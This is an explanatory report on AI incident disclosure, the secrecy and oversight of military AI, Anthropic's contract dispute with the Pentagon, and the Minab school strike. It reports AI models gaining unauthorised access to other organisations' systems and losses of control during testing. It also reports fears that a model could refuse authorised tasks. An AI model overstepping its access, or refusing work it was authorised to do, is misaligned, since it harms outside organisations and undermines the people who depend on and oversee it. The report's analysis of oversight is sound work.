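When companies are compared by how many incidents they disclose, one that looks harder for failures or reports them more honestly can seem worse, as with the chemical companies' emissions reports. Suppose one company has 100 failures, notices 80 and discloses them all, while another has 400, notices 40 and discloses 20. The second company discloses a quarter as many incidents despite having four times as many failures. NASA has the same difficulty with its aviation reports and warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is.

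Anthropic missed a case of unauthorised access to another organisation's systems when it first searched the records of its models' tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search covered about 141,000 records and found three such cases. The fourth was in a set of records that the search had not covered. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no others as severe. The total of four does not include an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

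OpenAI's figure of 80 is for losses of control during testing, while its figure of 100 is for organisations it notified. One incident can affect several organisations, and a loss of control may affect none outside the company.

A company's incident count is more useful if the company also publishes how many records it searched, how it searched them and what it counted as an incident. A second, independent search would help estimate how many incidents the first one missed. Suppose OpenAI's staff find 40 incidents in a set of records, outside assessors find 30 in the same set, and 20 are on both lists. The staff found two-thirds of the assessors' incidents. If they also found two-thirds of all the incidents, there were about 60, and the two teams together found 50 of them. But if both teams used the same AI model to search, they would tend to miss the same incidents, and the true number would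 be higher.

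## Military and classified uses of AI

A military can lawfully hide almost everything about its AI systems, because an enemy could exploit the details. An AI company that hides a failure risks lawsuits and lost customers, but a military has no customers who might leave. Journalists see little of what a military does, and even the company that supplied a model may not know how the military uses it.

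Some military uses of AI become public only by accident. While defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in court, the Trump administration disclosed that xAI's model, Grok, had helped with strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). The rules for military AI can also be hard for the public to see. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The doctrine isn't classified, but the newest public version dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

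### Who can check a secret system?

In the United States, most of the checking falls to people who are allowed to see secrets.

| Control | What it can see | When it acts | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of weapons | The weapon's design and intended use | Before use | Yes, if the weapon is unlawful |
| Senior approval under Directive 3000.09 | Plans and test results for some autonomous weapons | Before development and again before fielding | Yes, but the deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need |
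| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | How a system performs in realistic trials | Mostly before full production | It can delay full production but not forbid it |
| Inspector general | Classified records and staff | Mostly after use | No, it can only recommend changes |
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents | Before and after use | Yes, if Congress withholds money or changes the law |

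Legal review mainly establishes whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, so a missile that passes can still hit the wrong building. Reviewers are also under pressure to work fast. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request for such a system must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. This requirement discourages careless refusals but also makes refusing more work.

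Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A working group prepares the file on each weapon and senior officials decide whether to approve it, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have ever rejected one.

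The latest published version of the directive is from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so outsiders will not be able to read all of the new policy.

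The testing office may soon have less capacity, as Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A Senate committee wants to give the office more to do. The committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the 3000.09 review into law, make the military keep records of how its systems select targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

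The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files and issue subpoenas. But the defence secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, when he dismissed more than a dozen others at different agencies.

Congress is the only body in the table that does not answer to the president. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at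 an early stage, and the principles are nonbinding guidance. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage, but they cannot force it to hire.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A supplier can also try to govern military AI through its contract. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

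The Pentagon argued that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use, and that private suppliers should not dictate military operations. A democratic case for this is that voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board. Commanders also need to know that a tool will not refuse an order during a mission.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit because the Pentagon writes many of the rules itself. For example, it can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress.

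On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.
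- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation under a different rule. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

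The judges agreed on more than the outcomes suggest. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about retaliation. It held that a company can be a supply chain risk even if its motives are good.

The case also shows how little a supplier can control after delivery. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports Lin's finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. The finding helped Anthropic's case, but a company without such access will usually learn that a customer has broken the contract only if somebody tells it. Training the model to refuse certain tasks works better, because the limit applies even when nobody from the company is watching. The appeals court treated the ability to build in such limits as a reason to distrust the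 supplier.

Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Crowell & Moring (2026) read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company can still refuse to sell, but the Pentagon can then turn to a competitor with fewer objections.

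### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

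The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, and was inside the same compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets, to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Officials have consistently told reporters that the military worked from outdated intelligence. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

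Maven's role in the mistake is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir responds that it was not responsible for supplying accurate data or spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Former military officials blamed humans, not AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

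These accounts can be partly reconciled, because staff may have trusted Maven to make a check that Palantir never promised. But three sources gave CNN a different explanation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency". If so, more warnings would not have helped much, but if staff saw no warning, better software might have saved the school. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

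Claude's role in the Minab strike is even less clear. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance would probably not have prevented the strike even if perfectly enforced, because the military says humans decided what to attack, and the surveillance limit concerned Americans.

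The formal controls would probably not have caught the mistake either. Legal review of a missile does not cover each building that someone later aims it at. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, whereas Maven made recommendations to people. Operational testers might have found the problem, but only if they had tested Maven with the military's real, outdated records.

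The Pentagon's specialists in protecting civilians were probably the people best placed to prevent the strike. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created an office for this purpose. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the problems included cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time to finalise targets.

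More checking would have been feasible. If comparing a fixed target with recent satellite images and public maps takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 people. The military could also have done much of this before the war, because the locations of buildings don't change. Public information about the school was also available on its own website.

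After the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request. In late March they were still waiting for an official explanation. Like the regulator in the Boeing case, Congress has strong powers but depends on the organisation it oversees for information. The lawmakers who wrote were also in the minority, and issuing a subpoena usually takes a majority.

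### Can cleared insiders replace public scrutiny?

Supporters of internal oversight can argue that secrecy changes who should check military decisions but does not prevent those checks. People with security clearances can read the intelligence behind a target, question the officers involved and stop a strike before it happens. Journalists can do none of this, and publishing a target list would help the enemy. Trump's memorandum makes a related argument, that trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability".

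The Minab investigation gives this view some support. KEYT reports that a US official told CNN the inquiry had to be independent of Central Command, which ran the operation, and of other agencies with a role in the strike. If the press accounts are accurate, the investigators were frank about failures on their own side. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 was also an insider, and an outsider could not have corrected the database.

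Critics reply that overseers with security clearances share the institution's aims. Most work for the department they check, and their superiors want weapons in the field quickly. An official who believes that delay will get soldiers killed may approve a doubtful system in good faith. If commanders ignore an overseer's warning, the overseer generally cannot take it to the press without risking prosecution. The public then cannot tell whether the overseer found nothing wrong or was ignored.

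The handling of the findings supports the critics. The investigators sent them to Central Command in April. The US official said the report had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed further investigation. Even if that is true, the command that carried out the strike has a report that the public cannot read. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies.

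Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Insiders can do that checking, and before a strike usually only they can. After a strike there is less reason to exclude outsiders, because the enemy already knows what was hit. The Pentagon could publish the Minab findings without revealing its intelligence sources, and report each year how many autonomous weapons its senior officials had reviewed, rejected or exempted, without naming the weapons.
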